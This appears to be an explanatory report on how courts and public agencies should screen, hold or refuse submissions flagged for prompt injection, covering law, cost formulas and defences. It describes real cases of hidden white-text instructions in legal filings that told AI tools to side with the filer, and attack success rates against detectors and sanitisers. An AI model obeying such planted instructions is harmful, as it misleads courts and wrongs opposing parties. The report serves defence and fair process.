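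An injection detector doesn't assess eligibility, and the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task. A supplier could therefore argue that the detector by itself is not high-risk. The argument is weaker if the detector is built into a benefits system and determines which claims the system considers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires an official to approve every refusal. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems. But if no official can find and release a blocked claim, nobody can reverse the output as Article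 14 intends.

The Act also supports screening. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, including through inputs designed to make a model err. A court that passed every filing to a model without protection could therefore fail to comply.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028, but that rarely concerns a benefits office or a court. The GDPR already applies.

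### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much process a person is due:

- the importance of what the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
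- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court disagreed, but the agency had already told him its tentative conclusion and reasons, and he could see his file and reply in writing. He could also get a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. Even the procedure the Court accepted was therefore much more generous than an automatic refusal with a generic error message.

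The earlier example of 100,000 submissions shows how the factors could apply. The detector flagged 2,880 submissions, of which 1,980 were innocent, and checking all the flagged submissions took 480 hours. That is about fifteen minutes of staff time for each honest sender spared a wrongful refusal. The check seems worth the time if a refusal could cost someone a week's benefit, but probably not if it only blocks a chatbot question that the user can rephrase in seconds.

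Due process protects only interests that the law treats as liberty or property. People already receiving a benefit to which a statute entitles them have such an interest. The Supreme Court has left open whether first-time applicants for such a benefit have one too, though several lower courts have held that they can. Someone seeking a discretionary grant usually has no such entitlement and must rely on the statute and the funder's rules for protection.

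*Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982) is especially relevant to documents that a filter stops. A worker in Illinois filed a discrimination complaint on time, but the state commission mistakenly scheduled the required conference five days after the legal deadline. The state's courts held that the error had ended his claim. The Supreme Court reversed because a state can't end a person's claim through its own procedural failure without giving them a chance to be heard. A claimant whose appeal sat in an agency's quarantine past the deadline could make a similar argument. That argument is more promising than those in the contract cases, which bidders generally lost, because the worker had a legal right to pursue his claim and no competing bidder was involved.

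In 2019, a federal appeals court allowed people whom Michigan's MiDAS system had accused of fraud to proceed with due process claims against state officials.

#### Public comments

When a federal agency proposes a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to invite written comments and consider the relevant ones. Courts also expect the agency to respond to significant comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to answer an important objection.

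An agency can't know whether a comment is significant if a detector rejects it and nobody reads it. A comment on AI policy might well quote an injection as an example. The agency may keep the comment away from the model that summarises responses, provided a person reads it. It doesn't have to answer every comment separately and can group thousands of identical ones. A court might not overturn the regulation if the missing comment would have made no difference, but the agency could show that more easily if it had kept the comment.

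#### Guidance for federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum classifies AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. A detector that refuses benefit appeals by itself would seem to qualify, but one that only sends them to a caseworker probably wouldn't, provided the caseworker actually makes the decision.

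For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum doesn't bind state benefits offices or courts, and a refused claimant probably couldn't sue to enforce it.

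### The Connecticut plaintiff who lost electronic filing

Judges dealt with real prompt injections in two 2026 cases. In the first US decision of this kind, a Connecticut court sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer. On 24 July 2026, he filed a motion for default judgment that contained instructions in white, 3-point type telling any AI model to agree with the filing and help reverse a clerk's earlier refusal.

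The court found the hidden text without a detector. It noticed that two filings had more white space than Elliott's others and then examined them closely, according to the order quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, write that Judge Walter Spader noticed the extra space himself while reading on paper. Unusual white space is weak evidence because many honest documents have it, but the court used it only as a reason to look more closely.

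The judge gave Elliott a hearing before deciding anything. His order set out what the court had found and called on Elliott to explain it, which let Elliott be heard on whether he had hidden the text and on what should follow. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the order at length. The notice, issued on 31 July, also warned the parties about concealing text. *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (QLS Proctor, 2026) reports that Elliott filed more hidden text on 3 and 4 August, including a message in which he hoped the court couldn't see it.

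At the hearing, Elliott said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems. Some earlier orders had consisted only of the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He described the later messages as a joke. The judge didn't find this credible, and called it "stunning" that Elliott had continued after receiving notice of the hearing. His response to the notice therefore also became evidence, because an innocent sender would have had good reason to stop.

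Connecticut's new court rules on AI dealt with inaccurate output, such as invented citations, and did not mention hidden instructions. Judge Spader relied instead on the good-faith certification required of everyone who files a document, and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge that the other side can't see or answer. He wrote that Elliott was free to address AI systems in visible text, and that hiding the instruction was itself evidence of a malicious purpose.

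That inference is reasonable when the hidden text is a command to side with the person who filed the submission. It would be unsafe for hidden text in general, because a scanner or a template may have added it.

Elliott lost access to electronic filing and must now file on paper, in person. Judge Spader called this penalty "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct" and noted that the lawsuit could continue. The court ruled separately on the defendant's request to strike the complaint. Masnick and Moody's *prompt injection* quotes that ruling's criticism of the complaint's lack of focus. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had not influenced any ruling.

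Elliott objected that pale grey text could survive on paper and become readable again when scanned. This is possible, but white text would disappear, and a clerk is more likely to notice pale grey. The burden of filing in person is a more serious concern for other public bodies. What is a small inconvenience for one litigant may be impossible for a disabled claimant who lives far from the office, so an agency that copied the sanction would have to offer an alternative, such as filing by post.

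404 Media also gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and the response went against the motion. When asked about the injection, ChatGPT said it had ignored the text, but that its presence raised "a credibility and professionalism concern". A model that resists an injection might therefore still assess the sender less favourably because of it. An agency that lets a model assess flagged documents should check for this, because such a remark would be unfair if the flagged text were an innocent scan layer.

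### The Brazilian lawyers fined for white text

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, Brazil, fined two lawyers who represented a farm machinery operator in a claim against his employer. Their petition contained an instruction in white text for any AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received.

Galileu, an AI system used in Brazil's labour courts, raised an alert and blocked processing of the suspicious content, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*. *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that the court then changed the font colour to reveal the hidden words. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, credits the court itself with noticing formal anomalies in the document. Both accounts could be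 true if the judge investigated after the alert. In either case, the block kept the text from the model but still allowed the court to consider the petition, and a person dealt with the case.

The judge decided on the fine after this human check. It is doubtful that the lawyers had a chance to explain themselves first. None of the news reports mentions such an opportunity, and Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports one lawyer's statement that she had no access to the case file before the judgment. She also said she was a former partner of the other lawyer and worked only in other areas of law. If that is correct, the judge could have found out by asking before the judgment who wrote the text and who merely had her name on the petition.

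The lawyers also told the press in a joint statement that they were trying to protect their client from AI, and that the command was aimed at the employer's defence, which lawyers write, and not at the judge. The wording partly supports this, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. The judge had considered both possibilities and found that the lawyers meant to mislead any AI that the employer or the court might use. Saying that they meant to sabotage an opponent's software is a weak defence, but that is a different accusation from manipulating a judge, and the lawyers could have answered it before the ruling.

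The fine was about R$84,250, which was 10% of the value of the claim and half the legal maximum. The judge imposed it even though the text had caused no harm, reasoning that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document. Brazil's procedural code normally leaves it to lawyers' professional body to punish them, but the judge held that this protection didn't cover sabotage. Sagin, who chairs a bar association's AI committee, considers that view legally sound. The lawyers have said they will appeal.

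The judge let the worker's case proceed, reasoning that only his lawyers had control over the petition and that he was not to blame. The employer had not filed a defence, and the judge granted part of the claim. An agency faces the same situation when an adviser or relative prepares someone's form. Refusing the form would punish the claimant for text that another person may have added.

The president of the state bar association suspended both lawyers for 30 days on 14 May, two days after the judgment, and opened disciplinary proceedings, according to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*. He cited the gravity of the facts and the national attention. In Rondônia, another state, the bar suspended a lawyer who was still under investigation before it had received the court's formal notice, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente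 advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). A temporary suspension can be justified if someone is likely to do further harm, but publicity is a poor reason for one, and a suspended lawyer loses work even if the investigation later clears them.

Other Brazilian judges have imposed smaller fines. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge in Paraíba refused a lawyer's urgent request to suspend fines totalling R$32,800. *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reports that Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, fined a lawyer R$5,000. The fine in Pará was about seventeen times as large as Moraes's, partly because the judge tied it to the value of the claim.

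### Guidance that asks first, and a prompt that doesn't

A week before the judgment in Pará, a judicial policy centre in the state of Minas Gerais published guidance on hidden prompts. *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026), from the Tribunal de Justiça do Acre, a court in another state, later adopted it in full. Under the guidance, a judge must warn the person before imposing a fine of the kind used in Pará. The guidance suggests first issuing an order that asks the party whether the petition contains a hidden prompt and explains the possible consequences.

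The court in Acre also adopted a security protocol in which the response depends on how serious the signal is. The AI tool warns its user about a suspected injection and, in serious cases, withholds its draft until the user confirms that it should continue. The document remains in the case, as it did in Pará.

However, the same guidance undermines its own advice with a sample prompt for judges to give their AI tools. Under the prompt, a tool that finds an injection must first show the judge a notice that quotes the text and names the document and the people who filed it. It must then add a chapter to the draft judgment that condemns the party, sets the maximum fine, and orders letters to the bar association and the criminal prosecutor. The notice makes the finding easier to check, and the judge would still have to sign the draft, but the draft would already condemn the party before anyone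 had asked the party for an explanation. The prompt also directs the penalty at the party, who in Pará was the only person the judge considered blameless.

The guidance describes prompt injection as inherently intentional. That may be right as a definition, but a detector's flag doesn't establish that a particular document fits it. A tool that drafts a conviction after every flag would also draft convictions for false positives. A better prompt would keep the notice but have the tool draft a neutral question to the party instead of a conviction.

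### Screening, refusal and punishment

The courts in Connecticut and Pará punished the people they held responsible but still dealt with the underlying claims. The table sets out the process for each step, based on these cases and on the rules on data protection and fair procedure. Details vary between countries.

| Step | What the public body should establish first | What the sender should get |
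|---|---|---|
| Screening | A lawful purpose, and tests of the detector on its own kind of documents | General notice that software checks submissions |
| Refusing to consider the submission | A legal power to refuse, and a reason why a person can't simply read the document | Prompt notice, a reason, and an official who can reverse the refusal and keep the original filing date |
| Penalising the sender | A legal power to punish, and evidence that this person deliberately tried to manipulate the system | The allegation and evidence, a chance to answer before the decision, a human decision-maker and an appeal |

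Screening requires the least process because it doesn't have to change the outcome for the sender. A caseworker can read the claimant's form without the model and decide the claim on time. But if screening delays the payment by a month, the claimant is worse off, and the agency should treat the delay like any other decision that affects a payment.

Refusal is hard to justify even when the injection is real, because an official can still read the document without the model. Some bodies have explicit power to go further. Bush and Gray point out that the US patent office's rules allow it to strike a paper from the record or end a proceeding if a filing breaches the required certification. They also advise treating a flag for hidden text as a reason to review the document.

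A benefits agency can't assume it has the powers Judge Spader used. Courts have inherent authority over their own proceedings, while an agency generally has only the powers that legislation gives it. Before fining a claimant or barring them from its website, the agency needs to identify a rule that allows this. A general security policy probably isn't enough, particularly if the claimant had no way of knowing about it.

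To impose a penalty, the agency also has to prove more than it would for a refusal. The detector's score is evidence about the text and doesn't show who wrote it or why. Elliott admitted writing the hidden instructions and repeated the conduct after a warning, but most cases will be less clear. If the sender says the text came with a template or an adviser prepared the file, the agency should check that claim before it decides. The right to be heard before an adverse decision is a general principle of EU law, and national authorities must respect it when they apply that law.

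An entry in a fraud database can also act as a penalty. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. Until someone has investigated, the record should state only that software flagged a passage, the date it did so, and the passage's exact words.

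## How should an agency choose between refusing, holding and passing a flagged input?

Where the law leaves a choice, an agency can compare the expected harm of each response and the staff time it takes. Refusing a flagged input harms the sender if the input is innocent, and passing it to the model may do harm if it is an injection. Holding it for review takes staff time, and the reviewer may still refuse an innocent input or pass an injection.

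Let p be the chance that the flagged input is an injection, A the harm of a successful attack, R the harm of refusing an innocent person and c the cost of a review. Reviewers wrongly release a share m of injections and wrongly refuse a share f of innocent inputs. The expected cost of each response to one flagged input is then:

- pass: pA
- refuse: (1 − p)R
- hold: c + pmA + (1 − p)fR

The agency chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. Because the detector has already flagged the input, p, the probability that the input is an injection, is the detector's precision, not the much lower base rate.

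### Where the rule comes from

The idea comes from research on machines that can decline to answer. Chow (1957) looked for the best design for a machine that reads printed characters. Chow gave a weight to each kind of error, to correct readings and to "rejections", where the machine names no character. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the rule that best balances errors and rejections.

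*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that "reject" in this literature means that the machine abstains, and a human expert can then take over. An input that Chow's machine rejects therefore corresponds to one that an agency holds for review, not one it refuses.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for when a machine should abstain from answering a yes-or-no question. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and otherwise abstains. An agency needs a more general rule because a missed attack and a wrongful refusal rarely do equal harm, and the human reviewer can also be wrong.

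Medicine offers a closer match, because a doctor who suspects a disease can treat it, leave it untreated or test first (*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*). *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces this approach to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) give the formulas for a test that is sometimes wrong. Those formulas match the agency's rule if the disease is replaced by an injection, treatment by refusal and the test by human review, except that they leave out the cost of the test.

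*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* adds that a test makes sense only if its result may change the decision. By the same logic, an agency wastes money on review if it would refuse the document whatever the reviewer found.

### A worked example

Suppose a successful attack on a benefits system does $5,000 of harm and a wrongful refusal does $1,000, roughly the value of the three weeks of stopped payments in the California example. Suppose also that a review costs $20, and that reviewers release 20% of injections and refuse 5% of innocent inputs. These values are illustrative.

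Passing is cheaper than holding when p is below

(c + fR) / ((1 − m)A + fR) = 70 / 4,050 ≈ 1.7%

and refusing is cheaper than holding when p is above

((1 − f)R − c) / ((1 − f)R + mA) = 930 / 1,950 ≈ 48%

Between these limits, holding is the best choice. The detector in the earlier example had a precision of 31% when one submission in a hundred was an injection and 4% when one in a thousand was, so the agency should hold flagged inputs in both cases. It doesn't need to know p exactly, because any value between the limits leads to the same choice.

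The range is narrower when reviewers are less accurate. The last row below uses the share of dangerous commands that the paid testers let through in Anthropic's experiment.

| Injections that reviewers release | Pass if p is | Hold if p is | Refuse if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 1.7% | 1.7% to 48% | above 48% |
| 50% | below 2.7% | 2.7% to 27% | above 27% |
| 86% | below 9.3% | 9.3% to 18% | above 18% |

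If reviewers miss half of the injections, the agency should no longer hold inputs when the detector's precision is 31%, because refusing them would be cheaper. A promise of human review is therefore worth little until the agency has measured its reviewers' accuracy.

### When review costs more than it saves

Review is most valuable when passing and refusing cost the same, because that is when a wrong guess costs most. Holding can be the cheapest response for some value of p only if

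c < (1 − m − f) × AR / (A + R)

In the benefits example, the right-hand side is $625, so a $20 review easily meets the condition. For a chatbot that gives out public information, a successful attack might do $50 of harm and a wrongful refusal $1, since the user can rephrase the question in seconds. The right-hand side is then about 74 cents, which is less than a review would cost, so holding is never worthwhile.

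The agency then has to choose between passing and refusing, and refusing is cheaper when p is above R / (A + R), which is about 2% here. Automatic refusal can therefore be reasonable even if 19 in 20 flagged messages are innocent. This is the strongest argument for automatic refusal, but it depends on the values of both A and R. If the chatbot has no secrets and no access to records, an attack might do only $5 of harm, and passing would be cheaper whenever p is below about 17%.

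An agency can also easily underestimate the harm of a refusal. Refusing the earlier question about a part-time job could cost the user far more than a dollar. If the average refusal did $100 of harm and the average attack $50, passing would be cheapest up to a precision of 56%. An agency should estimate R from the questions people ask its chatbot, including those that would be expensive to refuse.

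### Choosing the values

The rule needs a probability, and a detector's score is not a reliable one. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimated probabilities make the rule's results worse than they could be. An agency can reduce this problem by using the precision it has measured for each type of document instead of the score.

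Sometimes the agency will have no such measurement. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish inputs that are hard to classify from inputs unlike anything in the training data, and abstaining may be justified for either. If a detector flags a letter in a language it was never tested on, the agency has no basis for estimating p, and holding the letter is safer than relying on an average.

The formulas also assume that every injection that reaches the model succeeds. If only a share s succeeds, the agency should replace A with sA. At the 32.7% success rate that Man and colleagues measured for fixed attacks on Qwen3-Next-80B, holding would be cheapest between 5.2% and 73%. At the 0.1% they measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the expected harm per injection would be $5, and a $20 review would never be worth its cost. But an agency that relied on the lower figure would be assuming that attackers don't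 adapt.

Intuition is a poor substitute for these estimates. De Rooij and colleagues report that health workers in Rwanda would start treating a patient for tuberculosis when the probability of disease reached 52.5%, while calculated thresholds ranged from 2.7% to 11.9%. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the intuitive threshold was 25% and the calculated ones were between 2.0% and 5.9%. This may be because people feel worse about causing harm than about failing to prevent it.

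An agency could have a similar bias in either direction. A security team would hear about every successful attack but might never hear from the people its filter refused, so it could easily set R too low. De Rooij and colleagues describe a way to reveal such biases. Researchers in South Africa gave doctors hypothetical patients with varying probabilities of disease and inferred the threshold from their choices. It was 79.6% for stable hospital patients and 3.4% for unstable ones. An agency could give the same flagged documents to its security staff and its caseworkers and compare their choices.

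The rule has two further weaknesses. It adds up harm regardless of who suffers it, so the total can be low even when the same second-language writers are repeatedly refused. And p can change in response to the policy, since attackers may send more injections to an agency known to pass flagged inputs.

### Reading the document without the model

For a filed document, the agency can also have an official decide the matter without the model, as suggested earlier for doubtful cases. The reviewer's error rates m and f then don't matter, but the decision takes extra time. The table uses an assumed cost of $60 for half an hour of extra time and takes its other values from the benefits example.

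| Precision | Pass | Refuse | Hold for review | Read without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $200 | $960 | $108 | $60 |
| 31% | $1,550 | $690 | $365 | $60 |
| 47% | $2,350 | $530 | $517 | $60 |
| 90% | $4,500 | $100 | $925 | $60 |

Holding is expensive in the lower rows because a reviewer who wrongly releases an injection sends it to the model. Reading the document without the model avoids that risk and is the cheapest response in every row. Refusal would be cheaper only if precision were above 94%.

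The result depends on the cost of reading. A fifty-page appeal might take an extra four hours to read by hand, which would cost $480 at the same rate. At a precision of 4%, a short review followed by normal processing would then be much cheaper. An agency can combine the two by releasing documents whose flags are obviously false and reading the rest by hand.

Reviewing every flagged input can also take a lot of staff time. If the detector flags 2,088 of 100,000 submissions, as in the earlier example with one injection in a thousand, half an hour for each comes to 1,044 hours, or about 26 weeks of full-time work. At these values, the review would cost about $125,000, while refusing everything flagged would do almost $2 million of harm to innocent senders. An agency may be tempted to refuse anyway, because the staff cost would fall on its own budget and the harm would fall on the senders.

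### Bicakci's design for grant evaluation

Bicakci describes a full procedure for a funder that uses a language model to help score proposals:

1. The agency computes a hash of the original file. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Software makes a clean copy with only the visible text and the section structure, and computes a hash of the copy.
3. The software applies the four screening rules described earlier and records anything suspicious in a sanitisation report.
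4. The model scores the clean copy in a protected part of the computer that even the hosting company can't read. The hardware signs a record of the model, scoring rubric and prompt in use, and an outside verifier compares it with the versions the agency has approved.
5. The system signs and timestamps a record containing both hashes and the model's scores and reasons. The sanitisation report goes with it.
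6. A human panel receives this record and the original proposal, makes the funding decision and logs any disagreement with the model.

The design's main strength is that an applicant who suspects the agency dropped part of a proposal can ask an auditor to check. The auditor compares the hashes with the stored file and verifies that the cleaning step followed the agency's policy. Few public bodies could otherwise prove which text their model had processed.

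Bicakci reports no trial of the design and says the signed record doesn't establish that an evaluation is fair or correct. For example, if the cleaning step removed all the text from a searchable scan, the system would still produce a valid signature for the score.

The order of the steps is a more serious problem for flagged proposals. The model scores the proposal before the panel sees the sanitisation report, which is a form of flag and continue. If an injection survives sanitisation, the panel receives a distorted score together with the warning, and may find the score hard to disregard. The design allows appeals to an independent auditor but gives the applicant no chance to explain a flag before the panel decides.

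A simple remedy for both problems is to stop after the third step whenever the report contains a finding and have a person review it. Grant rounds usually last months, so the pause would matter little. Bicakci also suggests a lighter version for small grants. A funder could start with the hashes, the clean copy and the report, which need no special hardware, and add the protected computing later if the sums justify it.

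### A procedure for a filed document

An agency that receives forms, appeals or evidence could build on this as follows.

1. Store the original file, its hash and the time of arrival before the detector runs, and count that time for any deadline. The receipt should come from the system that stores the file, so that it doesn't give false assurance as Rick Aviation's did.

2. If the detector flags the file, keep it from the model but leave it in the caseworker's normal list, with its deadline showing. Staff could easily forget a document in a separate security folder. The agency still needs an ordinary virus scan, which looks for harmful code instead of harmful sentences.

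3. Have an official read the original without a summary or score from the model. If the flag is clearly false, the official can release the file for normal processing. Otherwise the official decides the case from the document itself and leaves any question of misconduct for later.

4. Tell the sender if the flag delays the case or changes how the agency handles it. The message could read: "We received your form on 3 March, and that date counts. A security check stopped our software from reading it, so a member of staff will read it instead. You do not need to send it again." Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, likewise advise operators to tell users when a filter has removed something and let them refine the request, instead of failing silently.

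5. Let the sender explain the passage or supply a clean copy, which keeps the original filing date. The agency should also keep the first version, since the sender may later need to prove what it contained. If the agency still refuses the document, someone who was not involved in that decision should hear the appeal.

6. Log the detector's version, the flagged passage, the official's finding, the time taken and the effect on the case. From these entries the agency can calculate precision and the cost of review for each type of document. To estimate how often reviewers are wrong, it also needs the planted test cases described earlier.

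The procedure is meant for documents with consequences. Applying all six steps to a question about opening hours would take far more effort than preventing a refusal is worth.

### Removing the suspicious part

An agency might avoid the choice by sanitising the input, which means deleting the injection and processing everything else. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 50-page financial report that becomes useless if a detector discards it because of a single injected sentence.

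Their tool, SONAR, compares each sentence with the operator's instruction, such as "summarise this document". A small language model estimates how strongly the instruction supports or contradicts the sentence, which gives an alignment score a, and how strongly the sentence contradicts the instruction, k. SONAR then calculates a suspicion score:

q = z(k) + z(−a)

Here z is the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the document's average. SONAR removes sentences whose q is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's average, then removes neighbouring sentences that seem to belong to the same injection. It also starts removal from any sentence that looks like a command.

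In the main test with Llama 3 8B, at most 1.9% of attacks succeeded after SONAR had cleaned the text. Attacks designed to evade SONAR succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. Cleaning innocent texts lowered the share of tasks that five models carried out properly by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

That loss understates the risk for a benefits office. If SONAR finds no outlier, it removes the most suspicious sentence anyway, so every innocent letter of two or more sentences loses at least one. The test mostly measured whether the model still did the requested task, rather than whether its answer was factually correct, so a fluent summary that left out the claimant's second job could have counted as a success. SONAR would probably also delete "please ignore my previous application and use this one", because it is a command.

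*PISanitizer* (2025) tells a small model to follow any instructions in the document, then removes the words that receive the most attention from the model if that attention is above a threshold. Injections that work well on models are therefore easier to detect. On questions about research papers, the tool cut the success rate of a strong combined attack from 92% to 0%, and answers about clean papers were as good as before. The documents ran to thousands of words, so they were closer in length to an appeal bundle than SONAR's short texts were. But research papers rarely contain instructions to the reader, while letters to an agency often do, so the result on clean papers may not hold for clean letters.

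*SecInfer* (2025), however, found earlier cleaning tools only marginally effective, particularly against computer-optimised attacks. Datta and colleagues also tested a defence in which a language model paraphrases the text before the main model reads it. In 82.7% of cases, the paraphrasing model carried out the injected task itself.

Sanitising is safest when only the model depends on the cleaned copy. The official should get the original with the deleted words marked, and decide from that. A wrongly deleted sentence then makes the model's summary worse but doesn't remove the claimant's words from the case. An agency that sends its staff only the cleaned text has refused part of the document without telling anyone.

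### Limiting what the model can do

Reducing a system's permissions limits the damage an injection can do without changing the text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls least privilege the foundational guideline for this. Under least privilege, a system has only the permissions its current task requires and loses them when the task ends.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compares this approach with a detector on 76 AgentDojo tasks, using published runs of an older GPT-4o agent. With the tool filter in the table, a model chooses the tools a task needs before the agent reads any outside text.

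| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Injection detector | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The filter stopped about as many attacks as the detector, without the detector's large loss of useful work. *AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar loss with a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which completed 89.5% of ordinary tasks without the PIGuard detector and 54.4% with it.

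Filters can also interfere with ordinary tasks. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports one AgentDojo test in which a tool filter had a false positive rate of 17.5% and the agent completed 72.2% of ordinary tasks. With a defence that only repeated the user's request, the agent completed 84.5%, but more attacks succeeded (18.6% on average, against 5.6% with the filter).

Shavit's own system is more precise. It turns the user's request into a plan that lists the permitted tools and, where the request determines them, the permitted values, such as the recipient of an email. Ordinary code then checks each action against the plan. The strictest version let 2.0% of attacks through but blocked something in 31.1% of ordinary tasks. A looser version, which left out the rules about the order of steps and let the agent look up the user's own data freely, let 4.3% of attacks through and blocked something in 8.8%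 of ordinary tasks.

Letting an agent look things up freely did not make the harmful step of an attack more likely to succeed, because the harm usually comes when the agent sends or changes something. Fetching web pages was an exception, since an agent can leak data through the URL it requests.

Shavit also had a second model review the actions that the looser version still flagged. This model received the user's request and the plan but none of the outside text, so instructions injected into that text could not reach it directly. It released 7 of 28 harmless actions and none of 226 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per action. An agency could use such a model to shorten the queue before human review.

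These security figures come from replaying old logs, which assumes that an agent gives up when the code blocks an action. Shavit also tried a current model, GPT-5.2, without any defence, and it followed none of the 20 injections it read. The study therefore doesn't measure how much reduced permissions benefit the newest models. Shavit also did not test attackers who adapt to the system.

Permissions have to cover the values an agent passes to a tool as well as the tools it may use. A list of allowed tools would not stop an attack in which the agent uses a permitted tool with a value the attacker chose, such as a legitimate payment function with the attacker's account number. *ToolFence* (2026) deals with attacks of this kind.

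### The claimant's form

If a claimant types "please ignore my previous application and use this one" into an information chatbot, the agency should usually let the message through, provided the chatbot can't see or change records. The model can then explain how to replace a form. If the chatbot has access to data worth stealing, a refusal with a clear message and a phone number is acceptable, because the claimant learns at once that the request didn't go through.

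When the same sentence appears on a filed form, the six-step procedure applies. The official sees two applications and a request to use the later one, which takes a minute to understand. The flag is clearly false, so the official can pass the form to the model or continue by hand. Refusing the form would save that minute but risk a wrong payment.

### A grant proposal with hidden text

A wrongly refused applicant can lose a year's funding, and a successful injection can take money from a better proposal. If each does $20,000 of harm and a careful review costs $100, with the same reviewer error rates as in the benefits example, holding is cheapest when p is between about 6.5% and 82%.

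Reading the proposal without the model may add even less work, because the panel receives every proposal anyway and loses only the model's help. The funder should therefore treat the proposal as filed on time, have someone outside the panel examine the flag, and let people score the proposal without the model if any doubt remains.

This creates a fairness problem that doesn't arise with benefit claims, because grant applicants compete. If the model tends to score more generously than people do, a proposal that people score without it is at a disadvantage. The funder can check for this by having people score a random sample of unflagged proposals without the model and comparing the two sets of scores. If they differ, the funder should leave the model's scores out of the final ranking.

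### An agent that can change records

For an agent that updates addresses or payments, the harm from an attack depends mostly on what the agency allows the agent to do. The other values in the table come from the benefits example.

| What the agent can do | Harm of an attack | Pass if p is | Hold if p is | Refuse if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change any record by itself | $50,000 | below 0.17% | 0.17% to 8.5% | above 8.5% |
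| Change only the sender's record | $5,000 | below 1.7% | 1.7% to 48% | above 48% |
| Draft a change for an official to confirm | $500 | below 16% | 16% to 89% | above 89% |

At a precision of 4%, the agency should hold flagged inputs in the first two cases but can pass them in the third. Limiting what the agent can do therefore saves review time and reduces the harm.

An agency would have to change Shavit's method before using it. In AgentDojo, a trusted user makes the request and the attack arrives in other people's text, so the system can safely derive the permitted actions from the request. When a claimant writes to an agency, the letter is both the request and the possible attack. If the software derived the permitted actions from the letter, an attacker could ask for the permissions the attack needed.

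The agency should set fixed permissions for each type of form. A change-of-address form could allow only a change to the address on the sender's own record, with the claim number taken from the secure login, not the text. The agency should also limit data lookups to the sender's own record. Reading the user's own files was harmless in Shavit's tests, but an agency's database contains other people's files.

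A change of bank details also needs an identity check. Shavit's audit did no better than chance at detecting when another person had taken over a session, because that person's requests defined what the agent was allowed to do. Before the change takes effect, an official should therefore confirm it with the claimant through a phone number or address already on file, whether or not the detector flagged the message.
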